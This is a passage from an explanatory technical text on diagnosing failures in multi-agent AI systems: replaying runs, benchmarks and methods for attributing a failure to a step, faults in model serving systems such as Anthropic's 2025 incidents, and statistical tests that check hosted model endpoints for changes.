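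Reruns also turned successes into failures. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful tasks three times each, with the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, set to zero. Of the 162 attempts, 85 failed. In another task, the evaluator counted a rerun as a repair when it gave the accepted answer for how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve, although its output said the system had relied on general weather patterns because it had not found the data.

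Luan and colleagues built SymTrace to reduce the influence of chance. It records every response from a model or tool. During a replay, it checks that each request matches the original and returns the recorded responses up to a chosen step. The AI system then runs live from that step. Without any edit, these replays reproduced the original failure 80.78% of the time, compared with 67.97% for complete reruns.

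They also tested edits with SymTrace, giving each method one attempt per failure. Inserting an instruction at a step that showed signs of trouble repaired 20.15% of the failures, compared with 3.73% for interventions at a random step and 1.31% for those at the last step. Because all three methods had the same number of attempts, lucky reruns alone are unlikely to explain the difference. But the most successful method both chose a better step and gave more specific advice, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Replaying from the same suspicious steps without the advice would have done so.

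Luan and colleagues did not test DoVer. Their objection to complete reruns only partly applies to it, because DoVer keeps the steps before the edit. Everything after the edit can still vary, so a fair test has to compare edited and unedited replays from the same point.

Suppose the bank's engineer replays a failed run 40 times without an edit, and 12 replays give the right fee. She then corrects R's message, and 18 of 40 replays give the right fee. The success rate has risen from 30% to 45%. The standard error of the difference is

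√(0.30 × 0.70/40 + 0.45 × 0.55/40) ≈ 0.107,

so the gap of 0.15 is only about 1.4 standard errors. If the edit had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in six. At the same success rates, she would need about 80 replays of each kind for the gap to reach two standard errors.

A clearer effect takes far fewer runs to detect. If five unedited replays all give €30 and five edited ones all give €20, the difference is unlikely to be luck. If the edit made no difference, the five €20 results would all fall in the edited group only one time in 252. She should alternate the two kinds of replay, in case the model's provider changes something partway through. It also helps to include a harmless edit, such as rewording the old page without changing its rates, because new wording alone may change how M reads the page.

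### The cost and side effects of a replay

The corrections and ratings for the captioning study's full set of fixes cost $1,850. Nearly half of that, $900, was spent on the language model, where the corrections helped least. DoVer replaces the human workers with a language model, but running each of its 432 edits three times required 1,296 replays. Ma and colleagues also had to add a way to save and restore the agents' state, which they say took considerable engineering work.

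A replay also depends on things outside the system. If somebody has updated the bank's search index since the failure, R will fetch the current page, and a complete rerun will give €20 without any edit. The engineer avoids this by replaying R's recorded message instead of running R again. She cannot do this for the steps after the edit, which have to run live. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia refused a request it had answered in the original run.

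If the bank's assistant could also make transfers, a replay that runs this step live might send the student's €2,000 a second time. Returning the recorded confirmation instead would prevent this, but Luan and colleagues point out that a stored success message does not recreate whatever the original action created. If the replay starts from an empty test account, a later step that looks up the transfer will not find it, and the run may fail for a reason unrelated to the fault. The bank would therefore need a test copy of its account system that it could restore to the right state before every replay.

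## Finding the failing step in an AI agent's record

Before correcting a message and replaying a run, the engineer has to decide which message to suspect. The bank's assistant produces only four messages per question, but AI agents that research a question on the web can take more than a hundred steps. Failure attribution means using the trace of a failed run to identify the agent responsible and the step where it went wrong. This takes people a long time, so researchers have tried using language models to do it.

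### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the collection of 184 failed runs that Ge and colleagues later used to test FAMAS. CaptainAgent, a program that assembles a new team of agents for each task, produced 126 of the runs. Magentic-One produced the other 58, and many of their logs are much longer. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) counts between 5 and 130 steps per Magentic-One log, and 20 of these logs have at least 59.

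The step to find is the earliest decisive error. An error is decisive if the run would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step. Let *Z* be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and let τ(*t*) be the run as it would have gone with step *t* corrected. The responsible step is then

the smallest *t* for which *Z*(τ(*t*)) = 0,

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at that step. Nobody reran the systems to check this. As Liao and colleagues point out, the labels rest on expert judgement.

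Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model to find the responsible step. The all-at-once method gives the model the whole log and has it identify the agent and the step. The step-by-step method reveals one step at a time and stops as soon as the model reports a mistake. Binary search has the model choose which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains.

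*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the following scores for a model that is not given the correct answer to the task. Some come from the original experiments and some from the paper's reruns.

| Method | CaptainAgent: right agent | CaptainAgent: right step | Magentic-One: right agent | Magentic-One: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 59.52% | 15.87% | 48.28% | 5.17% |
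| Step-by-step | 28.30% | 17.80% | 34.30% | 6.90% |
| Binary search | 30.10% | 16.60% | 36.20% | 6.90% |
| Random choice | 29.10% | 19.10% | 12.00% | 4.20% |

On CaptainAgent's logs, none of the three methods found the right step as often as random choice did. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *StepFinder* when they reran the methods with GPT-4o. The methods found 12% to 16% of the responsible steps in these logs, compared with 15% for random choice. Telling the model the correct answer helped on CaptainAgent's logs, where the step-by-step method's accuracy rose to 27.40%, but made almost no difference to finding the step in Magentic-One's logs.

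### Inputs missing from the log

The scores are low partly because the Who&When logs contain what each agent produced but not everything it received. Suppose the program that assembles M's prompt has dropped the student's account type. A log of outputs shows the current policy page followed by a calculation at 1.5%, so M appears to have read the wrong row. The full prompt would show that the account type was missing and that the fault lies in the program that assembled the prompt.

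Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, examined all 184 cases and judged that in at least 21% of them, developers could not reliably attribute the failure from the outputs alone. They built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, an agent that repairs software. A small program between the agents and the language model saved every request and response, so the benchmark has the complete input to each step. It also includes the systems' prompts and code, and a copy of each system for replays.

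Three experienced developers labelled the runs. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step was, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. Even with the complete trace and the same instructions, they disagreed about some failures and settled their differences by discussion.

The table shows how well GPT-4o did on these traces when it also had the correct answer to the task or, for SWE-Agent, the test results. The figures are averages over the three systems.

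| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 62.2% | 28.1% |
| Step-by-step | 60.9% | 16.7% |
| Binary search | 38.9% | 12.9% |
| Agent that can open any step | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same agent with replays | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The fourth method lets GPT-4o list the outputs of all the steps and then open any step to read its full input. When Chen and colleagues hid the inputs, its accuracy at identifying the failing step fell from 30% to 19%, and to 17% when they also hid the description of the system. Its accuracy at identifying the responsible agent fell proportionally less, from 66% to 54%. An agent's role often shows which kind of work went wrong, but to find the failing step, the reader needs to know what input the agent had at the time.

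Binary search did worst, although it is the best strategy for a chain of modules when somebody can judge each intermediate message. In a log of 16 steps, the language model has to choose the correct half four times, and one wrong choice permanently excludes the responsible step. The search succeeds 41% of the time if each choice is right 80% of the time, but only 13% of the time if each choice is right 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues measured a success rate of about 13% on their logs, most of which were longer than 16 steps.

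In the replay method, GPT-4o lists up to three suspected steps and what each should have produced. The system then runs again up to a suspected step, where an edited request steers the agent away from the supposed mistake. GPT-4o then checks whether the mistake recurs in the next three steps, whereas DoVer lets the run continue to the end. The rise from 30.3% to 33.3% amounts to six more traces out of 220, a small gain for the effort of keeping a replayable copy of every system. Chen and colleagues also do not report any unedited replays for comparison.

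Mistakes made early in a run are especially hard to find. Chen and colleagues found the right step for 8% of Magentic-One's failures that began early, 19% of those that began in the middle and 52% of those that began late. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble for dozens of steps, while a late mistake often contradicts something already in the log.

### Newer models on the same logs

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests several commercial models newer than GPT-4o on Who&When. The table gives their scores, rounded to the nearest percent.

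| Model | CaptainAgent: right agent | CaptainAgent: right step | Magentic-One: right agent | Magentic-One: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

Newer models find the responsible step far more often than the early results suggested, even though the logs still omit the agents' inputs. Chen and colleagues' scores with GPT-4o therefore probably understate what a current model could do with complete traces. However, some of the improvement may have come from newer models seeing Who&When's labels in training, since the dataset has been public since 2025.

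The differences between the models are too small to rank them. Zheng and colleagues do not state the size of their test set, but their unrounded percentages all fit 63 CaptainAgent logs and 28 Magentic-One logs, about half of each group. One log changes a CaptainAgent score by 1.6 percentage points and a Magentic-One score by 3.6. Opus 4.8 found the right step in 11 of the 28 Magentic-One logs, and Opus 5 found it in 10. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5's score on these logs runs from about 21% to 54%.

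Zheng and colleagues also tested seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They conclude that the commercial models are only modestly better on the Magentic-One logs and that a larger model alone would not solve the problem. But their figures for that comparison suggest a bigger difference, since the best small model found the right step in 3 of the 28 logs and the weakest commercial model found it in 7.

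### Probing the model that reads the log

Zheng and colleagues then looked inside the small models. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the numbers a network computes at one point and adds them up with learned weights. As a model reads a log, the probe gives each step the score

*s* = *w* · *x* + *b*,

where *x* is the list of numbers the model has computed by the end of that step, rescaled to a common range, and *w* and *b* are the learned weights. The step with the highest score is the probe's answer. Zheng and colleagues trained two probes for each layer of each model, using logs in which the responsible step was known.

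The probes identified the failing step much more often than the models' written answers did. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the probe found the right step in 30 of the 63 CaptainAgent logs, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 9. In Magentic-One's 28 logs, the probe found it in 8 and the best prompting method in 2. Across the seven models, accuracy on CaptainAgent's logs ranged from 37% to 48% for the probes and from 11% to 24% for the best prompts. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap, meaning that the models contain the information but fail to express it.

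Another possible explanation is that the probes learned from labelled examples, while the prompted models received no such training. If mistakes tend to occur early, or one kind of agent makes most of them, a probe can learn to favour those steps even when the model shows no sign of having recognised an error. Zheng and colleagues could have tested this by training a classifier on only each step's position and the agent's name, but they report no such comparison. They also do not say how they chose which layer's result to report. If they chose the layer that did best on the test logs, the scores are too high.

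Zheng and colleagues tried to make the models express the information with a method they call grafting. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that pass information from one place in a text to another. The researchers picked out heads that often attended most strongly to the responsible step, used a vote among those heads to select a step, and fed the result into the heads that shape the written answer. This raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on CaptainAgent's logs from 14% with the best prompt to 30%. The result is better evidence than the probe that the model's own activity points towards the mistake, although choosing the heads also required labelled examples.

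Probing and grafting need white-box access only to the model that reads the log, so the bank could use its own small open model to read M's traces even though it cannot see inside M. It would first need many past failures where someone had already found the responsible step.

### Following an error through the log

Other researchers leave the language model as it is and organise the log for it. Wang and colleagues built CHIEF, which turns a log into a causal graph. A language model divides the run into subtasks and records each agent's observations, thoughts, actions and results. It draws arrows from earlier results to the later steps that used them, and describes what a good result for each subtask would have been. CHIEF then works backwards from the last subtask and marks the steps that fell short.

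A single mistake may cause several steps to fall short. If a marked step received good inputs, CHIEF attributes the failure to that step. Otherwise, it follows the arrows back to the point where the information first went wrong. The engineer used the same principle to tell R's fault from M's when she judged each module only on what it had received. When agents keep repeating themselves, CHIEF attributes the failure to the planner if it keeps giving the same instruction, or to the agent carrying out the instructions if that agent keeps failing while the planner tries new approaches. Finally, CHIEF discards any error that a later step corrected.

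With DeepSeek-V3.2 as its language model and the correct answer supplied, CHIEF found the failing step in 52.00% of CaptainAgent's logs and 29.31% of Magentic-One's. With only the graph, and without the written standards and the rules for assigning blame, its accuracy on CaptainAgent's logs was 24.60%. CHIEF used about 55,000 tokens (short pieces of text) for each Magentic-One log, compared with about 432,000 for FAMAS, including its repeated runs.

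Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, starts at the wrong final answer and collects the earlier steps whose information contributed to it. It then goes through those steps in order, using a language model to mark where an error entered, where later steps passed it on or changed it, and where a step corrected it. A second search looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. Each search proposes up to two steps, and the language model chooses the one whose correction would most plausibly have made the run succeed.

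When it used GPT-4o and wasn't given the correct answer, EMFA found the failing step in 50.00% of CaptainAgent's logs and 32.76% of Magentic-One's. When Liao and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the candidates directly, accuracy fell to 29.35% and 18.97%. Both versions used the same model and final selection step, so this is good evidence that tracing the error's path helps. The loop search mattered mainly for CaptainAgent, where accuracy dropped to 33.33% without it.

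Liao and colleagues also report that EMFA beats CHIEF by 4.40 percentage points on CaptainAgent's logs and 3.45 on Magentic-One's when neither method is given the correct answer, but this comparison does not show which method is better. The difference on Magentic-One's logs amounts to two logs. CHIEF's scores were obtained with DeepSeek-V3.2, and the choice of language model can change accuracy by more than these differences. EMFA's accuracy on CaptainAgent's logs fell by almost ten points when Liao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

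Both methods only use a language model to predict the effect of a correction. They can help the engineer choose where to make an interface edit, but they cannot replace the edit itself. The language model may also make the same mistakes as M and so fail to detect them.

Zhu and colleagues' StepFinder uses a language model only to turn the text of each step, and the name of the agent, into lists of numbers. A much smaller network reads these lists in both directions and gives each step a score. StepFinder then adjusts the score:

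final score = learned score + β × change + γ × position.

"Change" measures how sharply a step differs from those before it. "Position" falls evenly from 0 at the first step to −1 at the last, and γ sets how strongly StepFinder favours early steps. Zhu and colleagues included the position term because they expected early decisions to cause most failures and later anomalies to be consequences.

StepFinder's network was trained on about 4,200 failed runs, most of which a language model had invented along with the step responsible for the failure. StepFinder found the right step in 29.63% of CaptainAgent's logs and 22.99% of Magentic-One's. It took 0.61 seconds per CaptainAgent log, compared with 2.92 seconds for the fastest prompting method. It may be more useful for producing a shortlist, because its top three candidates included the right step in 60.31% of CaptainAgent's logs, though only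 30.46% of Magentic-One's.

The extra weight on early steps could mislead the bank. With γ at 0.4, the value Zhu and colleagues set for CaptainAgent's logs, StepFinder would give R a probability of 30% and C a probability of 20% if all four of the assistant's steps were otherwise equally suspicious, only because R comes first. Removing the position term lowered accuracy on both parts of Who&When by about three points, so weighting early steps more heavily suits those logs. The bank would have to check whether its own failures also tend to begin early.

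Trained methods can do better on other collections of failures. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on a benchmark called TracerTraj. The paper's own method, also called ASCon, found the right step in 63.29% of the runs, StepFinder in 52.66%, and all-at-once prompting in 20.51%. These figures cannot be compared with the Who&When scores because the runs and labels are different.

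### Three rules for naming the responsible step

A score also depends on which answer the benchmark counts as correct. Suppose the bank's student again asks about sending €2,000 abroad, and the assistant produces this trace.

| Step | Module | What it did | Rule that names this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | Sent the current policy page and an irrelevant page about card fees | First mistake |
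| 2 | M | Took 1.5% from the standard row and requested 1.5% of €2,000 | Earliest decisive error |
| 3 | T | Correctly computed €30 | |
| 4 | C | Compared €30 with the current page and passed it | Missed check |

The simplest rule is to name the first mistake, which is R's irrelevant page. In practice, the step-by-step prompting method follows this rule even when the benchmark's labels follow another, because it stops at the first mistake the language model flags.

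Under Who&When's rule, a mistake is decisive if correcting it would have saved the run, and the earliest decisive mistake is the failing step. Assume that M misreads the table with or without the extra page. Removing the page then leaves the fee at €30, so R's mistake was not decisive. M's mistake was decisive, because if M had requested 1%, T would have computed €20 and C would have passed it. C's mistake was also decisive, because C could have corrected the fee, but M's came earlier and is therefore the failing step.

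Chen and colleagues instead look for the step at which failure became inevitable. They do not blame an earlier mistake if a later module had the job of catching it and could have done so. Under their rule, the fault lies with C, because C had that job and the current page, and the assistant could still have given the right answer until C passed the €30.

The engineer would examine a different module under each rule. Removing R's irrelevant page would not fix this fee. Repairing M would fix it, but C would still let other wrong fees through. Repairing C would also fix it, but the assistant would then depend on C to catch every mistake M makes. If the bank applied Chen and colleagues' rule to all its failures, it would attribute to C every wrong fee that C had enough information to correct, because C always comes last. The totals would show how well C works, but not how often M makes mistakes.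 If R had sent only last year's page, C would not have had enough information to detect the problem, and the fault would be attributed to R under the same rule.

The last two rules are harder to apply when modules behave randomly. Chen and colleagues define the responsible step as the first one after which every possible continuation fails. Taken literally, this definition rarely applies before the end of a run, because a later language model might still correct the mistake by luck. The people labeling the runs therefore have to decide which module should have caught the mistake. Under Who&When's rule, a correction may save the run in some replays but not others, so someone has to decide how often it must succeed before the error counts as decisive.

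Responsibility can be unclear even when everyone agrees on the rule. In a run that Wang and colleagues describe, the task required a place within a five-minute walk, and the agents ignored that condition. The failure became visible at step 19, but it could have come from the orchestrator's instruction at step 14 or the web-browsing agent's work at step 16, depending on how clearly the orchestrator had to repeat the condition.

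When no single correction would save the run, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. Suppose the bank ran the assistant without C, M used 1.5%, and T added an abolished charge of €5. The answer would be €35 instead of €20. Correcting M alone would give €25 and correcting T alone €30, so this rule names M, although the engineer still has to repair both.

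The choice of rule affects how much a high score means. A method that named M in the trace above would be right by Who&When's standard and wrong by TraceElephant's. Some methods also have their own rules for dividing responsibility. CHIEF, for example, has rules for dividing it between planners and the agents that carry out their plans. EMFA has similar rules, so part of its accuracy may come from following the same conventions as the people who labelled Who&When. Before the bank uses such a method, it should label some of its own failures by the rule it cares about and test the method on those.

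## Telling a faulty model from a faulty serving system

A trace may show that M wrote the wrong rate. But the bank sends its requests to another company, which runs M and returns the text. The fault may therefore lie in M's weights (its trained parameters) or in any stage between the weights and the answer.

| Stage | What it does | How a fault could turn 1% into 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | A new instruction to be brief discourages M from working through the account type |
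| Routing | Chooses a server for each request | The request goes to a server set up for a different kind of work |
| Compiler | Translates the model's calculations into instructions for a chip | The translated program gives wrong results under some conditions |
| Hardware | Carries out the instructions | A defective chip multiplies two numbers wrongly |
| Numerical precision | Limits how many digits each number keeps | Rounding reverses the order of two almost equally likely tokens |
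| Token selection | Picks the next token using the model's probabilities | The software loses the most likely token |

Suppose M reads the table correctly and gives "1%" a probability of 0.97 and "1.5%" a probability of 0.03. If the software loses the most likely token, M writes "1.5%" every time, and the trace looks the same as if M had read the wrong row.

### Three overlapping faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in its serving system that made its Claude models' answers worse in August and September of that year.

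| | Misrouted requests | Corrupted output | Faulty token selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
| Platforms | Anthropic's own, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI | Anthropic's own | Anthropic's own |
| Ended | 4 to 18 September | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet 4) | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) |

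The first fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long texts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent more short requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second was a configuration error on servers with TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third came from a compiler bug that sometimes made the software drop the most likely token.

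Anthropic does not list every comparison its engineers made, but the dates, platforms and models show what each comparison could establish.

Dates alone could have misled the investigators. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but that day's change only exposed more people to a routing fault that had begun 24 days earlier. The other two faults began so close together that the investigators could not have told them apart by their starting dates.

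Comparing platforms was more informative, because Bedrock and Vertex AI offer the same models but had neither the second nor the third fault. If the same weights work on one platform, they cannot by themselves explain a failure on another. The misrouting occurred on all three platforms, but it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Vertex AI. Bad weights would have affected all three at similar rates.

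Comparing models helped locate one fault but not another. The corrupted output affected three models with different weights, so a cause in the serving system they shared was much more likely than three separate defects appearing on the same day. The token-selection fault came from the compiler and appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). But Anthropic confirmed it only in Haiku 3.5, which made it look like a problem with that model.

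Sonnet 4 had two of these faults at once, and possibly all three. Suppose misrouting spoils 10% of its answers and corruption independently spoils 3%, so that together they spoil 12.7%. If engineers fix only the corruption, 10% of answers will still be bad and users will keep complaining. The engineers might then wrongly conclude that the corruption did not matter.

The routing was also "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up questions were likely to go there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted during this period, while others noticed nothing. For the bank, sticky routing could make a serving fault look like a stable defect in M, because repeating the question in the same session would give the same wrong answer.

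### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. These tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. On a 500-question benchmark, for example, misrouting 0.8% of requests affects four questions. If a model usually scores 80%, its score has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so four extra wrong answers would not stand out.

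An evaluation also cannot detect a routing fault unless its questions go through the same routing as customers' questions. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the search too, by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

### Ending a failure without locating the fault

A rollback puts an earlier version of the software back into service. This is a swap test that a provider can run because it still has the old version. If the failure stops, something in the new version was necessary for it, but a release may contain many changes, so the rollback alone may not identify which one.

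In a notice quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic said that a new release of its inference software, which runs the models, had made Opus 4.1 worse for 56.5 hours, until 28 August. Anthropic had rolled back the release for that model and was doing the same for Opus 4. The dates and models match those of the corrupted output. The postmortem says that Anthropic identified the corruption and rolled back the change on 2 September, so the earlier Opus rollback seems to have ended the failure in those models before anyone knew the exact cause.

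The token-selection fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature zero and added a workaround. Engineers later traced the fault to a mismatch in numerical precision. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. As a result, two operations that should have ranked the same token highest could rank different ones highest, and the software then dropped the most likely token.

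In August 2025, Anthropic corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a separate fault in approximate top-k, a fast method of finding the most likely tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether it did depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

Anthropic observed the fault on Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change on 4 September. On 9 September, Willison (2025) quoted a notice that the incident was resolved, but on 12 September Anthropic rolled back Opus 3 as well, because users' reports fitted the same fault. Anthropic could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled that model back as a precaution, which removed a possible cause without showing that the model had been affected.

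If the rollback restored the old workaround, it stopped the failure by hiding the compiler fault again. A short program located the fault by reproducing the error on TPUs but giving correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic then replaced approximate top-k with an exact version, which was not as slow as it had been.

### Faults in the product around the model

Anthropic used a different approach in 2026, when users again complained about Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions and that an AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company could immediately confirm that its API (the interface through which other companies' software uses the models) and the inference software were unaffected. Anthropic therefore looked for the fault in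 the product that assembles requests and sends them to the model.

Engineers found three changes. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which determines how long the model thinks before answering. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the length of answers.

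Engineers tested the system prompt by removing one line at a time and running a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed that the length limit lowered performance by 3% on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, although earlier tests lasting several weeks had found no harm. The method resembles BugDoc's search through settings and has a similar weakness, because removing single lines can miss harm that comes from a combination of changes. Anthropic says the length limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes.

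The reasoning bug took more than a week to find and confirm. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One of them suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Another clue was that the bug prevented the system from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A defect in the weights would not directly prevent this reuse.

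Anthropic later had its own models review the faulty code changes. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 missed it. This was easier than the original search because the engineers already knew which changes to examine. This kind of review also works only on the parts of the system that people wrote as code.

### Inference that does not repeat

Even a working serving system may give different answers to the same request. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that this happens even at temperature zero, when the software always picks the most likely token. Willison quotes the paper's conclusion that the main cause is variation in server load, which changes the batch size.

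Batch size can affect a model's output because it can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Such a difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the batch size and the number and version of the graphics processors can all change a model's answers significantly. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, where one different token early on can lead to a different line of thought.

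An engineer at the bank cannot recreate the batch from a failed run, because it contained other customers' requests. If a fault occurs only at certain batch sizes, as the compiler fault did, her replay may succeed even though nobody has fixed the fault.

### Processors that compute wrongly without an error signal

A defective processor can return a wrong result without reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Suppose the provider runs M on 500 groups of chips that share requests equally, and one chip is defective. Its group handles about 0.2% of requests. The failures need not coincide with a software release, and they may affect every model that runs on that group. A compiler fault, by contrast, can affect every chip that runs the same program.

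The provider can look for the defect by sorting failures by machine and repeating the same calculation on another group of chips. Because this is a hardware fault, an identical working chip is a suitable replacement for the suspect one. Repeating the calculation on the same chip is a weaker test, because the chip may make the same mistake twice. After finding the faulty group, the provider must still find the defect within it, and the group can be large. Anthropic, for example, spreads each model over tens of chips or more.

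Non-repeatable inference makes this comparison harder. Two sound groups may produce slightly different numbers, so the provider has to either decide how large a difference counts as a defect or use software that gives the same result whatever the batch size, such as the code Thinking Machines published. The bank can do neither, because it does not know which chips answered its question.

### Testing a hosted model from outside

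What the bank can do is save some of M's answers while the assistant works well and compare them with new ones later. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied it to endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer their models. Their test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token and calculates

*D* = *A* + *B* − 2*C*,

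where *A* is the average similarity between two saved answers, *B* the average between two new answers, and *C* the average between a saved answer and a new one. If the saved answers match one another at 20 positions on average, the new ones also match at 20, and mixed pairs match at 17, then *D* is 6. To find out whether chance could explain this, the engineer shuffles the saved and new answers together many times and recalculates *D*.

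Gao and colleagues' test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models they had watermarked or stored at lower precision, using ten answers to each of 25 prompts and allowing false alarms in 5% of tests. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave different outputs from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1.

Results were less encouraging in the later *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), where the test's detection rate for a small model stored at lower precision stayed below 20% and was usually close to the 5% expected from false alarms alone. The same model could also look quite different when reputable providers ran it on different inference software.

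Newer methods use much shorter answers.

| Method | New answers per test | Result on commercial endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing (2024) | 250 passages | 11 of 31 differed from the published weights |
| Log-probability tracking (2025) | 10 single tokens with their probabilities (24 in the field) | 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints in over four months |
| Border inputs (2026) | 15 single tokens | 8 of 53 endpoints changed in 23 days |

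In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities for the first token of the answer. They averaged these for each token and measured how much the averages changed. On deliberately altered models, their method gave an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for model equality testing and 50% for guessing. Checking one endpoint every hour for a year would cost $0.14 instead of $146. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned probabilities.

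The 37 suspected changes are harder to interpret because nobody outside the providers knows what happened. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and the other two would not share details.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without probabilities. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which the two most likely output tokens are almost tied. The method benefits from non-repeatable inference because, at temperature zero, small variations in the calculation make the model alternate between the two tokens, while even a slight change to the model can make it return the same one every time. If each token normally appears half the time, three answers to one prompt will agree by chance in one case out of four, and all three answers will agree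 on each of five such prompts in only about one test in 1,000. The provider Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of the eight changes, in which it had redirected requests to a different model.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses one fixed set of prompts for all endpoints and accumulates evidence over time, so testers don't have to find new border inputs whenever a model changes.

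### A detected change can have many causes

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied companies that resell access to models and might substitute cheaper ones. They gave each model five prompts, 50 times each, asking it to choose among options such as letters, numbers or colours, and compared how often it chose each option. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost less than five cents.

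Miao and colleagues then kept the model and changed only its settings. GPT-6 Sol failed the test every time after larger changes, such as a long block of neutral text in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. They conclude that the test alone cannot show whether a difference comes from another model, an added tool or a change in the serving system. Their method for naming the substitute model was almost perfect in simulations, but the substitute was always on the list of candidates. If the real cause were a new system prompt, the method could still name the best-fitting candidate.

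A passed test does not rule out every serving fault either. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, there is an 89% chance that none of 15 independent test requests will go there. If the provider calculates the reported probabilities before it selects a token, tracking them will not reveal a fault in token selection.

The bank's engineer can narrow the search by running the same test along different routes. If M's answers have changed when she sends requests through the bank's software but not when she sends fixed requests directly to the provider, she should first examine how the bank assembles its prompts. If the direct answers have changed too, she can test the same model at another provider, if one offers it. A change at only one provider suggests that its serving system is at fault or that it has substituted another model. If the answers have changed at both, the cause may be new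 weights, or both may have installed the same faulty software.

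## Looking for the fault inside a single network

If the engineer has ruled out the prompt and the serving system, and M still takes the rate from the wrong row, the fault is probably in M's network, the mass of simple calculations that its weights control. She needs white-box access to examine it, so we assume from here on that the bank runs M on its own computers.

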